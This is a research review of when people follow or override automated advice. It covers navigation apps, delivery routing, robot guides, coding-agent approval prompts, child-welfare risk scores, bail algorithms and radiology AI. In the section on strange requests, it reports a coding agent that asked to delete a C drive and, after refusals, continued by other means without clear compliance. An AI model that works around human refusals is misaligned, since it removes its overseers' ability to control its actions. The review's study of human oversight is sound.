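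The RAC reports that ignoring the directions worked out for 84% of the drivers who did so. Because this figure counts drivers, it doesn't show how often deviating worked. Someone who has ignored the app fifty times and remembers a few successes could honestly say that it works out. Like Samson and Sumi's drivers, these drivers also couldn't see how long the route they didn't take would have taken.

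Drivers give similar reasons for ignoring official diversion signs. Road Safety GB's *Drivers say 'road ahead closed' signs are 'uninformative'* reports another RAC survey, in which only 30% said they always followed the yellow signs after a road closure. The most common reason for not following them was local knowledge of a better alternative (70%), followed by worry that the diversion would go miles out of the way (58%). In Samson and Sumi's study, "farther" was also among the most common objections to a route. About half of the drivers (52%) also said they just followed their sat-nav, so some had rejected one source of route advice in favour of another.

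Saving time is also a narrow test of a driver's choice, since a driver who stays in a queue may arrive later but avoid a more dangerous road. IAM RoadSmart's *Congestion and sat-navs diverting drivers onto higher-risk roads* reports that 54% of motorists had diverted from a motorway or main road because of congestion in the past year. The charity is concerned that many of these diversions lead onto more dangerous rural roads. Nation.Cymru's *Drivers told to consider ignoring sat nav directions*, which covers the same survey of 1,042 motorists and 114 motorcyclists, includes an appeal to drivers to consider whether taking a single-track road is worth saving a few minutes.

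### Compliance with newer kinds of navigation

Voice assistants could in principle ask drivers what they want from a trip. In *ProVoice* (2026), a study of assistants that start conversations with drivers, one participant worried that automatic rerouting would ignore a wish to save money or park on the street. Another preferred a less autonomous assistant so they could "stop right outside the building" instead of at a designated car park. These concerns resemble the private goals of Samson and Sumi's drivers, such as stopping for petrol or lunch, although the participants were commenting on a design, not refusing actual routes.

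*Navig-AI-tion* (2026) counted route deviations, but among 12 pedestrians rather than drivers. They walked with Google Maps, AI guidance, or AI guidance plus spatial audio, which makes sounds seem to come from a particular direction. Deviations of more than ten metres were least common with spatial audio. On one of the three routes, AI guidance alone led to more deviations than Google Maps, though the reported statistics imply that only three people walked that route. Most of these deviations were probably mistakes, so the study is better evidence of how clearly a system gives directions than of why people reject them.

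*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models compliance by assuming that a traveller who declines a recommendation takes a predetermined default, the shortest route on empty roads. Refusals in the model are therefore predictable, whereas Samson and Sumi's drivers left routes to find parking, avoid dark streets or follow a hunch about a traffic light. The model does account for the fact that a planner learns about compliance only when the recommendation differs from the default, a problem that also affected Samson and Sumi's count of acceptances.

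### Delivery drivers who change the plan

Private drivers seldom leave a record of both the planned and the actual route. Delivery companies often have both, and their drivers know the local area better than most drivers because they cover it every day. Li and Phillips (2018), in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, analysed a year of routes from a large soft drink company. They counted a route as deviating if the crew visited the stops in a different order from the plan, and they measured the extra distance in straight lines between stops, so their analysis leaves out the choice of streets.

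| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 7,644 | 47,881 |
| Average stops per route | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| Routes with a changed order | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| Extra distance on changed routes | 12.1% | 1.7% |

American crews changed the order far more often than Mexican ones, but each changed route added much less distance. How often people reject a plan is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they do. Across both countries, crews deviated on 75% of routes, and the extra distance was 2.6%. They deviated more, and added proportionally more distance, on routes with many customers or postal areas. The 75% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers removed depots and months with no recorded deviations, assuming the data had been entered incorrectly.

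Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations were "not adding economic value". That is too strong a conclusion to draw from distance alone. A crew might drive an extra kilometre to reach a shop before it closes, or to avoid waiting behind another lorry at a loading bay, and a measure of distance would count both as losses. The average could also include good decisions as well as bad ones. If half the changed routes had become 5% shorter and the other half about 10% longer, the average increase would still be close to 2.6%.

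Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, found much larger losses among couriers in Shanghai. They selected about 54,000 routes with 3 to 19 stops from data on 1.4 million deliveries. They trained a model to predict travel times, calculated the fastest order for each route, and recalculated it whenever a courier deviated. Couriers chose the computed next stop 47% of the time. The rate was below 30% with 14 or more packages left and rose to 65% with two left, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

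The researchers don't know which navigation tools the couriers had. The couriers may never have seen this route, so the 47% measures agreement with a calculation, not acceptance of advice. Distance mattered much more to the couriers than time. In the researchers' model, being next on the computed route adds 0.501 to a stop's score, and being farther away by a fraction *d*, in both distance and time, subtracts (1.265 + 0.318) × ln(1 + *d*). These amounts are equal when *d* is about 0.37, so a courier would typically pass over the computed stop if it was more than 37% farther than another one. The preference for nearby stops was stronger in the evening rush hour and when many packages remained.

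This supports the explanation that some drivers rejected a recommended route because it took them farther. Such a detour can be the fastest way to finish, but the driver sees the extra distance immediately and the time saved only later, if at all. Working out the best order in one's head is also very hard. Eight stops can be visited in 40,320 orders, so going to the nearest one next is an understandable way to simplify the choice.

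The model predicted that the couriers' routes would take 91% longer than the computed ones on average (median 54%). Actual times also exceeded predictions, by 98% on average (median 51%). Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that couriers did not know more about the traffic than the algorithm, since clever shortcuts should have made actual times shorter than predicted.

These figures probably overstate the loss. The researchers divided a courier's day into separate routes only at gaps of two hours or more, so an hour's lunch would count as travel. Their model also made sizeable errors on new data, and an algorithm that searches thousands of delivery sequences for the lowest predicted time will tend to choose one whose time the model has underestimated. Nobody drove the computed routes to check. Li and Phillips compared crews with a plan the company had issued and found a loss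 of a few percent, whereas the Shanghai study compared couriers with a theoretical best.

Experienced and inexperienced couriers in Shanghai chose the computed stop about equally often, but the inexperienced ones lost more time when they didn't. This is the clearest sign in these studies that knowledge makes deviations better. Experienced couriers seem to have chosen better moments to deviate, or better alternatives. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also cite research in which drivers with more experience or local knowledge delivered faster. Such drivers, they explain, may know to avoid a street outside a school in the morning, or to visit an office when somebody is there to sign for the parcel.

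Amazon and MIT tried to capture this knowledge in a 2021 competition to predict the routes that experienced drivers would find convenient, efficient and safe. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) argues, however, that a route drivers like isn't necessarily the cheapest. Drivers also don't see every drawback of a change. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) points out that the planned order affects how workers pack the van, so a driver who rearranges the stops may undo part of that work. But a planner who looks only at travel time may miss a customer's deadline. *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) contains planned and actual routes from two countries, along with delivery time windows, so researchers could check how often a longer route got a parcel there on time.

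### When drivers follow bad directions

Delivery data mostly show the harm in rejecting a decent plan. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) looked for cases of the opposite mistake, accepting a bad one, in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. They searched English-language news from 2010 onwards for catastrophic incidents involving navigation devices and found 158, in which 52 people died. Ninety were crashes, and in 31 the vehicle got stranded or stuck. Others were long detours. Some skiers, for example, set out for La Plagne in the Alps and arrived in a town called Plagne, 715 kilometres away.

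Several drivers accepted advice that somebody with local knowledge would have refused. One woman who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area, so "I just thought it was okay". A Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option, which took them onto a poorly maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. A man driving at night heard an instruction to turn right where a railway line ran beside a motorway slip road. He turned onto the tracks and had to jump out before a train destroyed his car.

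Among incidents with an identifiable technical cause, about half involved missing or wrong facts about a road, most often its surface, its width or the height of a bridge. The map showed the road but not what made it unsuitable for the vehicle. A driver can sometimes see the problem in time, but a lorry driver may notice a low bridge only after entering a street too narrow to turn round in.

Lin and colleagues report that 78% of the incidents involved people from outside the area, counting only the 100 or so incidents, out of 158, for which the articles gave enough information to tell. This doesn't show that visitors run a greater risk each time they use navigation. Visitors probably use it more than locals do, and if they accounted for 78% of its use, they would have 78% of the incidents even with no extra risk. The pattern agrees with what Samson and Sumi's drivers said about relying on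 the app in unknown places, but it is not independent proof.

Twenty-one of the fatal incidents involved distraction, so not all of these people were following bad directions. In five of the 21, the driver was using a feature that was not essential to navigation. One of these drivers killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The incidents involving distraction don't show whether people trust a route too much.

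A collection of news reports also can't show how often drivers follow dangerous advice. Newspapers favour deaths and unusual stories, and they don't report on the driver who looks at a flooded road and turns back. The RAC survey gives some idea of how many such drivers there may be. Eleven percent of users, or about 160 people, said their sat-nav had directed them the wrong way down a one-way street. Lin and colleagues found only seven incidents of driving on the wrong side of the road in several years of news. The two numbers are not directly comparable, and the RAC's question doesn't show how many drivers obeyed, but bad instructions are evidently much more common than reported disasters. Most drivers presumably notice the signs, and some who miss them avoid an accident by luck.

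A wrong instruction, though, can be wrong for every driver who receives it. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, from the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes cars and delivery trucks repeatedly getting stuck on a steep gravel road in Herisau that is closed to vehicles. The drivers are looking for a residential street. Each learns only from their own trip, so a resident who has watched twenty vehicles get stuck knows more about the advice than any of the drivers following it. The Swiss team, including Schöning, who also worked on the study of news reports, favours giving drivers more personal responsibility.

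### Following a robot that had already failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would keep following a robot guide after seeing it fail. The researchers had the robot lead participants to a meeting room. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, it took some of them into the wrong room first and drove in circles. With others it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then staged a fire by filling the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

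All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although they had used the other door a few minutes earlier and so, unlike a visitor in a strange city, had a familiar alternative. According to Georgia Tech, people in emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit in favour of the entrance they know. The robot's directions outweighed any such preference, as well as recent evidence that it made mistakes. Samson and Sumi's drivers also gave up familiar roads when they were in a hurry, but they had no comparable reason to doubt the app.

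All 26 participants followed the robot, but other people might not. If 11% of people would refuse in this situation, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 26 did. Most of the volunteers were students, and some may have suspected that the fire was staged or felt they ought to play along. The researchers also designed the robot's failures and the emergency, so the experiment can show that people are capable of following an unreliable guide, but not how often a driver or an office worker will encounter one.

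In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes, much as trust fell in the Seattle experiment. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) describes a similar split in the wider research. Some studies find that trust depends on a robot's performance, and others find that people quickly trust automation too much. Robinette and colleagues suspect that time pressure turned the robot into an authority figure. In other versions of their experiment, participants questioned the robot only when it made an obvious mistake during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

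## Does unfamiliarity make approvers more cautious?

Unfamiliarity had two opposite effects on drivers. Commuters avoided side streets they didn't know, but most drivers heading for a completely unknown place followed the app all the way. For a person approving an agent's actions, at least three things can be unfamiliar:

- The request: an agent working on a spelling mistake asks to delete a folder.
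- The subject matter: the agent proposes a change in a programming language the approver can't read.
- The AI system: the approver started using the agent yesterday and doesn't know what mistakes it tends to make.

A database engineer in their first week with an agent knows databases but not how the agent behaves. A marketing manager who has used the agent every day for a year may know its behavior well but still not understand the code it writes.

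### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

Research on industrial automation helps to predict what each kind of unfamiliarity will do. In the early 1990s, the psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that people use an automatic system when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job by hand. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators divided the work between manual control and three automatic controllers, and rated both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant manually. A statistical model combining the two ratings with each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. In simplified form, a person hands over the job when

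*T* − *S* > *b*

where *T* is trust in the automation, *S* is self-confidence and *b* is the person's bias. The biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, so someone who dislikes it has a high *b* and needs more persuading.

Trust on its own predicts much less. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed earlier experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.13 between trust and dependence on automation, so trust explained less than 2% of the variation. In Patton's own experiments, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. But Patton also cites research in which self-confidence influenced people's use of automation without accurately reflecting how good they were at the task, so the rule describes when people hand over a job without showing whether they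 should.

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances impaired their manual control, even when staying in manual control led to a catastrophic failure. They did switch to manual control when faults disabled the automatic control. Approvers start from the opposite position because the agent is already doing the work, so a reluctance to hand over control may do little to make them refuse.

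Refusing an action also doesn't mean taking over the job, because the agent may simply try another way. For an approver, *S* is better understood as confidence in judging the proposal or in managing without it. The rule then gives a different prediction for each kind of unfamiliarity. A strange request lowers trust in that particular action but doesn't change self-confidence, so the approver should become more cautious. An unfamiliar subject lowers self-confidence, so the approver should accept more. The effect of an unfamiliar system depends on what the approver expects of it. Someone who expects little will check a new agent closely and relax as it succeeds, but someone who expects too much will start checking closely only after the first bad mistakes.

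### Strange requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they respond to approval prompts. They interviewed 18 people who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 others using questions based on the recurring answers. Eight survey respondents had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so 107 answered the questions about prompts.

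| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| More likely to grant a request if they trust the tool or its maker | 57.0% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
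| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Developers explained their reasons in the interviews. One would probably approve a request that made sense for the task and decline one that seemed unrelated to it. Another reads more carefully when something is unfamiliar. A third recalled an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, despite being confined to a restricted environment. When an agent asks to delete something, this developer asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand. Doing it by hand is much like an operator in the pasteurisation plant switching off a controller.

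These answers support the prediction that a strange request makes people more cautious, but some of the caution is about possible damage rather than unfamiliarity. The most common trigger was the type of action, and 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant a request that only reads files. An approver might check the hundredth routine deletion of the day because deletions are dangerous, but approve without checking an unfamiliar command that seems only to read files. The survey didn't vary danger and unfamiliarity separately.

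These findings are also self-reported. Someone can check requests more carefully without refusing more of them, or refuse more without refusing the right ones. Some respondents also seem to have overstated their care or understanding. For example, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. In the full survey, 73.0% claimed to understand fully what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people had become less careful than the 33.6% who admitted it. They recruited through their own contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with stronger opinions about permissions than most users have.

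Even refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what was refused. The developer whose agent proposed deleting the C drive once turned down several requests while debugging. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued by other means, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

### Unfamiliar subjects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice errors in a coding agent's work. Each of the 36 participants worked on six short Python tasks with the agent's help. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks. On two others, its code contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and on the last two, it contained an error that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and that they could test the code themselves.

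Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, who fixed the errors in about two of 12 tasks and eight of 14 respectively. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Across all skill levels, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed an error.

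In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Participants had to find the fault in the code, or think to enter a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. In at least 37 of the 43 cases where participants missed hidden errors, they had gone beyond the compulsory checks, but often only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work.

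Some participants said they accepted code because they didn't understand it. One "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", accepted the code and ran the tests provided. According to Dissanayake and colleagues, participants reduced their oversight when the code was too large or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. The rule predicts this behavior, which is the opposite of a commuter avoiding an unfamiliar street. The success rates alone are weaker evidence, because beginners may have accepted more code of every kind, or may have been just as suspicious as the experts but looked in the wrong places.

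Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested the link between self-confidence and reliance more directly. They asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and let them request advice written by ChatGPT. People were more likely to request advice when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from each piece of advice. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check it thoroughly and missed important information.

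In a second experiment, with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who received advice. Seeing the advice increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. A person who asks for help because they feel unsure may therefore become confident without learning to judge the answer.

Usage records also suggest that knowing the subject helps people correct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated the user's expertise in the task. Novices' sessions ended in success verified by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared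 with 5% to 7% for everyone else. So people who don't know the subject don't accept everything, and once a failure is obvious, they may reject the whole attempt because they can't say what to change.

However, the comparison is partly circular. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so a session could get a higher rating because the user successfully corrected Claude. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and subject, but that doesn't remove this problem.

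In the same records, each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice. This complicates the idea that self-confident people rely less on automation. Experts may trust both themselves and the agent more, or they may just write instructions that the agent can follow for longer. In either case, they may still reject some of the work they hand over.

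People can have the knowledge that matters without knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Anthropic counts an accountant who has never used Python as an expert if they know which bookkeeping rules a script must follow. That accountant might well have thought of the refund test, because it depends more on understanding refunds than on knowing Python.

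Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of requests to carry out individual actions. Familiarity may help explain the difference, because a plan describes what the agent will build, which users generally know about, while a request may show only a line of code. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to get a revised version, so we can't tell from these rates how much familiarity matters.

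### Getting used to the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

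The first trend looks like growing complacency. A third of the practitioners in the survey had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% reduced their oversight after an agent had performed reliably. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. This is consistent with older research. In the pasteurisation plant, operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, and Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring.

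Anthropic instead favours the explanation that experienced users stop approving each action and start watching the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The main evidence is that experienced users interrupt more often, which they would have no reason to do if they had stopped paying attention.

Some of the increase could come from a change in how users stop an action. A user who sees every prompt can refuse the action, but a user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt it. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because interruption rates would have to differ between the two kinds of session by more than seems likely. Suppose the interruption rate depended only on whether approval was automatic, and all sessions had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval went from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt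 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others.

The rate per turn may also exaggerate how closely people are watching. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions, these users interrupt slightly less often per action than beginners. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Users gave corrections or missing technical context in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

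Experienced users may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time was an enthusiast, averaging about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings made new users more likely to approve each action individually.

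The interruptions strongly suggest that at least some experienced users still supervise their agents, but they don't show that watching an agent catches as many bad actions as approving each action would. An interruption can also come too late, for example after the agent has deleted a file. In the Python experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing hidden errors. With 36 participants, that result can't rule out a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that using agents teaches people to spot the agents' mistakes.

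Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, starting in August 2026. A new user who never sees an approval prompt may never have decided to trust the agent, so later figures on automatic approval will be hard to compare with these.

### Surprise depends on knowledge

Approvers seem to react to unfamiliarity in the same two ways as drivers. They report looking harder at a request that doesn't fit the task, as commuters do with a strange side street. When they don't know the subject, some accept the AI's work because they can't judge it, as drivers accept directions in a strange town. The evidence for extra caution is mostly self-reported. The evidence on unfamiliar subjects includes observed behaviour, but it comes from few people and mainly from programming.

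The two reactions are also less separate for approvers than for drivers. Any driver can tell that they have never been down a particular street, but an approver can recognise that a command is strange only if they know what a normal one looks like. Every command may be unfamiliar to a beginner, so the dangerous one doesn't stand out. One participant in the Python experiment noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, ran that test and found that the code failed. Somebody who hadn't understood that requirement would have seen only an example that worked.

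## Do people override an AI when they know something it does not?

Drivers rejected some routes because they knew something the route advice didn't account for, such as a gate across the road. People who work with an AI's recommendations give similar reasons for overriding them. But people who cite a missing fact don't always act on it, and acting on it doesn't always improve the decision. A social worker may point out a fact missing from a risk score but follow the score anyway, and a judge may override a score because of a fact that doesn't help predict the outcome.

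### What a risk score leaves out

The closest match to the driver interviews comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener looks up the family's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses hundreds of items of administrative data to score the risk of later harm, such as the child's removal from home, on a scale from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or more, the supervisor has to go through an override procedure to turn down an investigation.

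For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Workers said they decided whether to override based mainly on the details of the allegation and the family's situation. In one case, the score seemed high because the data included the child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and the workers sent the case for investigation.

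Information the tool lacks can also change what a recorded fact means. Past reports raise a family's score, but parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly. A screener who has spoken to the parents may recognise the reports as retaliation, while the tool only counts them. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who thought a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". Since 2018 the tool has taken the type of allegation into account, but a category such as "Parent/Child Conflict" doesn't show who is calling or why.

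Workers did not always act on what they knew. An analytics team monitors how often they override the highest scores, and some workers said they had followed a score against their own judgement to avoid being accused of not using the tool. Workers must also explain in writing why they override a high score, which they found tedious. The researchers watched screeners make seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions, too few to show how often a fact the tool lacks changes the outcome.

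### Scores that a fault made wrong

A software fault let researchers study what workers did when the score was wrong. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 referrals, excluding those where the law required an investigation or one was already open. Most of the errors were small.

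Workers investigated 66% of the families whose displayed score triggered the override procedure, and 57% of those flagged families whose correct score would not have triggered it. When the correct score was high enough to trigger the procedure, they investigated about 71%, almost regardless of the score they saw. Workers therefore rejected mistaken flags more often than correct ones (about 43% compared with roughly 29%), but they still followed more than half of the mistaken flags.

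Workers did better when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. Scores that were too high made little difference to how often workers investigated, except in the highest range. A worker who is worried about missing a child in danger may look harder for reasons to investigate than for reasons not to.

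These results don't prove that workers noticed the errors. Suppose a worker forms an opinion from the records and the call, then settles halfway between that opinion and the score. This worker would also investigate more of the families with underestimated scores, without suspecting a fault. The missing information wasn't necessarily local knowledge, because workers could still open the correct records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the workers' success. Many workers had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, so newer workers might not do as well.

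The outcomes suggest that the extra investigations were worthwhile. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were underestimated, but only 15% of the rest. According to Kawakami and colleagues, caseworkers don't see the score, so they were not simply repeating it. This shows only that people can improve on a faulty score, and overriding one that works properly might lead to worse decisions.

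Research also suggests that both the tool and the workers who use it reduce racial disparities. GroupLens reports that disparities were smaller in workers' decisions than in the tool's scores. Rittenhouse (2026) instead compared decisions made with and without the tool, and found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children in both investigations and removals from home.

### Judges who do worse than the score

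*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city to find out whether people improve on a working algorithm. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, an algorithm calculated the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

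A judge may override the algorithm just because they prefer to release more people, or fewer. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated lowest-risk would have done so, the judge's choices raised the rate from 15% to 17.5%.

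Nobody knows how the defendants a judge detained would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a given shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers looked at how misconduct changed as judges released more of the defendants below a given risk score, and extended the trend to the point where a judge would release all of them. This gave an estimate of what would have happened if the court had followed the algorithm.

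On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better. These shares account for chance variation, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which judges these are.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges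 also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted, which predict a good deal. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The better group was small and the groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that working in law enforcement makes people worse at the job.

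The judges also had less local context than the call screeners. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Much of their extra information was therefore a few more written details, such as an address, a description of the charges and a note from court staff. The judges' poor results show that people can misuse this sort of information, but a screener who has just talked to a child's teacher might not do as badly.

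Some judges may also have useful information and not act on it because following the algorithm is safer for them. Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even when the risk predictions did not, so new information can't account for the effect. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. Like the call screeners' fear of criticism, this could stop people from using what they know.

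### Doctors with and without the patient's history

In the studies of screeners and judges, the researchers couldn't control what people knew. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) controlled this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Every doctor saw chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned only from X-rays, and the researchers told the doctors so.

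Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five specialists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Adding the radiologists' judgments could still improve accuracy, as measured by how often a method ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. The AI alone scored 0.85, and the best statistical combination of the AI with radiologists who had seen the patient's history scored 0.88.

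The history reduced the average distance between doctors' estimates and the specialists' answer by 4%. Showing doctors the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found that doctors did not stay significantly farther from the AI's predictions when they had the patient's history. This doesn't show that they ignored the history, because it can confirm a prediction as well as contradict it, and even a doctor who used it perfectly might not end up farther away on average. The effect on accuracy is more informative. The history improved accuracy about as much with the AI's predictions as without them, so the predictions don't seem to have stopped doctors from using it.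 The doctors' main difficulty was in using the predictions.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how doctors combine the two sources. It uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, on a logarithmic scale:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(doctor's own odds)

A doctor who combined the sources correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so doctors gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a doctor's own estimate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply those odds by four. The doctor should then arrive at even odds, or 50%, but one with the estimated weights would reach only about 30%.

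This alone would make the AI less helpful, but not harmful. The harm comes from a second mistake: doctors treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, even though both come partly from the same X-ray. If a doctor has already taken a faint shadow into account, an AI prediction based on the same shadow adds little, but the doctor may count it again. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, doctors raised their estimates on average, although combining the sources correctly would have lowered them.

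In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), one of the two main factors that determine whether an AI's advice helps is how much it adds to what the person already knows. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) find that people respond too little to an AI more because they are overconfident in their own information than because they distrust the AI. This fits the earlier finding from industrial automation that trust alone is a poor predictor of whether people rely on a system.

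The experiment is limited as evidence about medical practice today because the doctors were assessing past patients and the AI dates from 2019. The specialists who set the standard for correct answers had also seen the history, so some of the benefit of showing it to doctors may come from giving them the same information the specialists had.

### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

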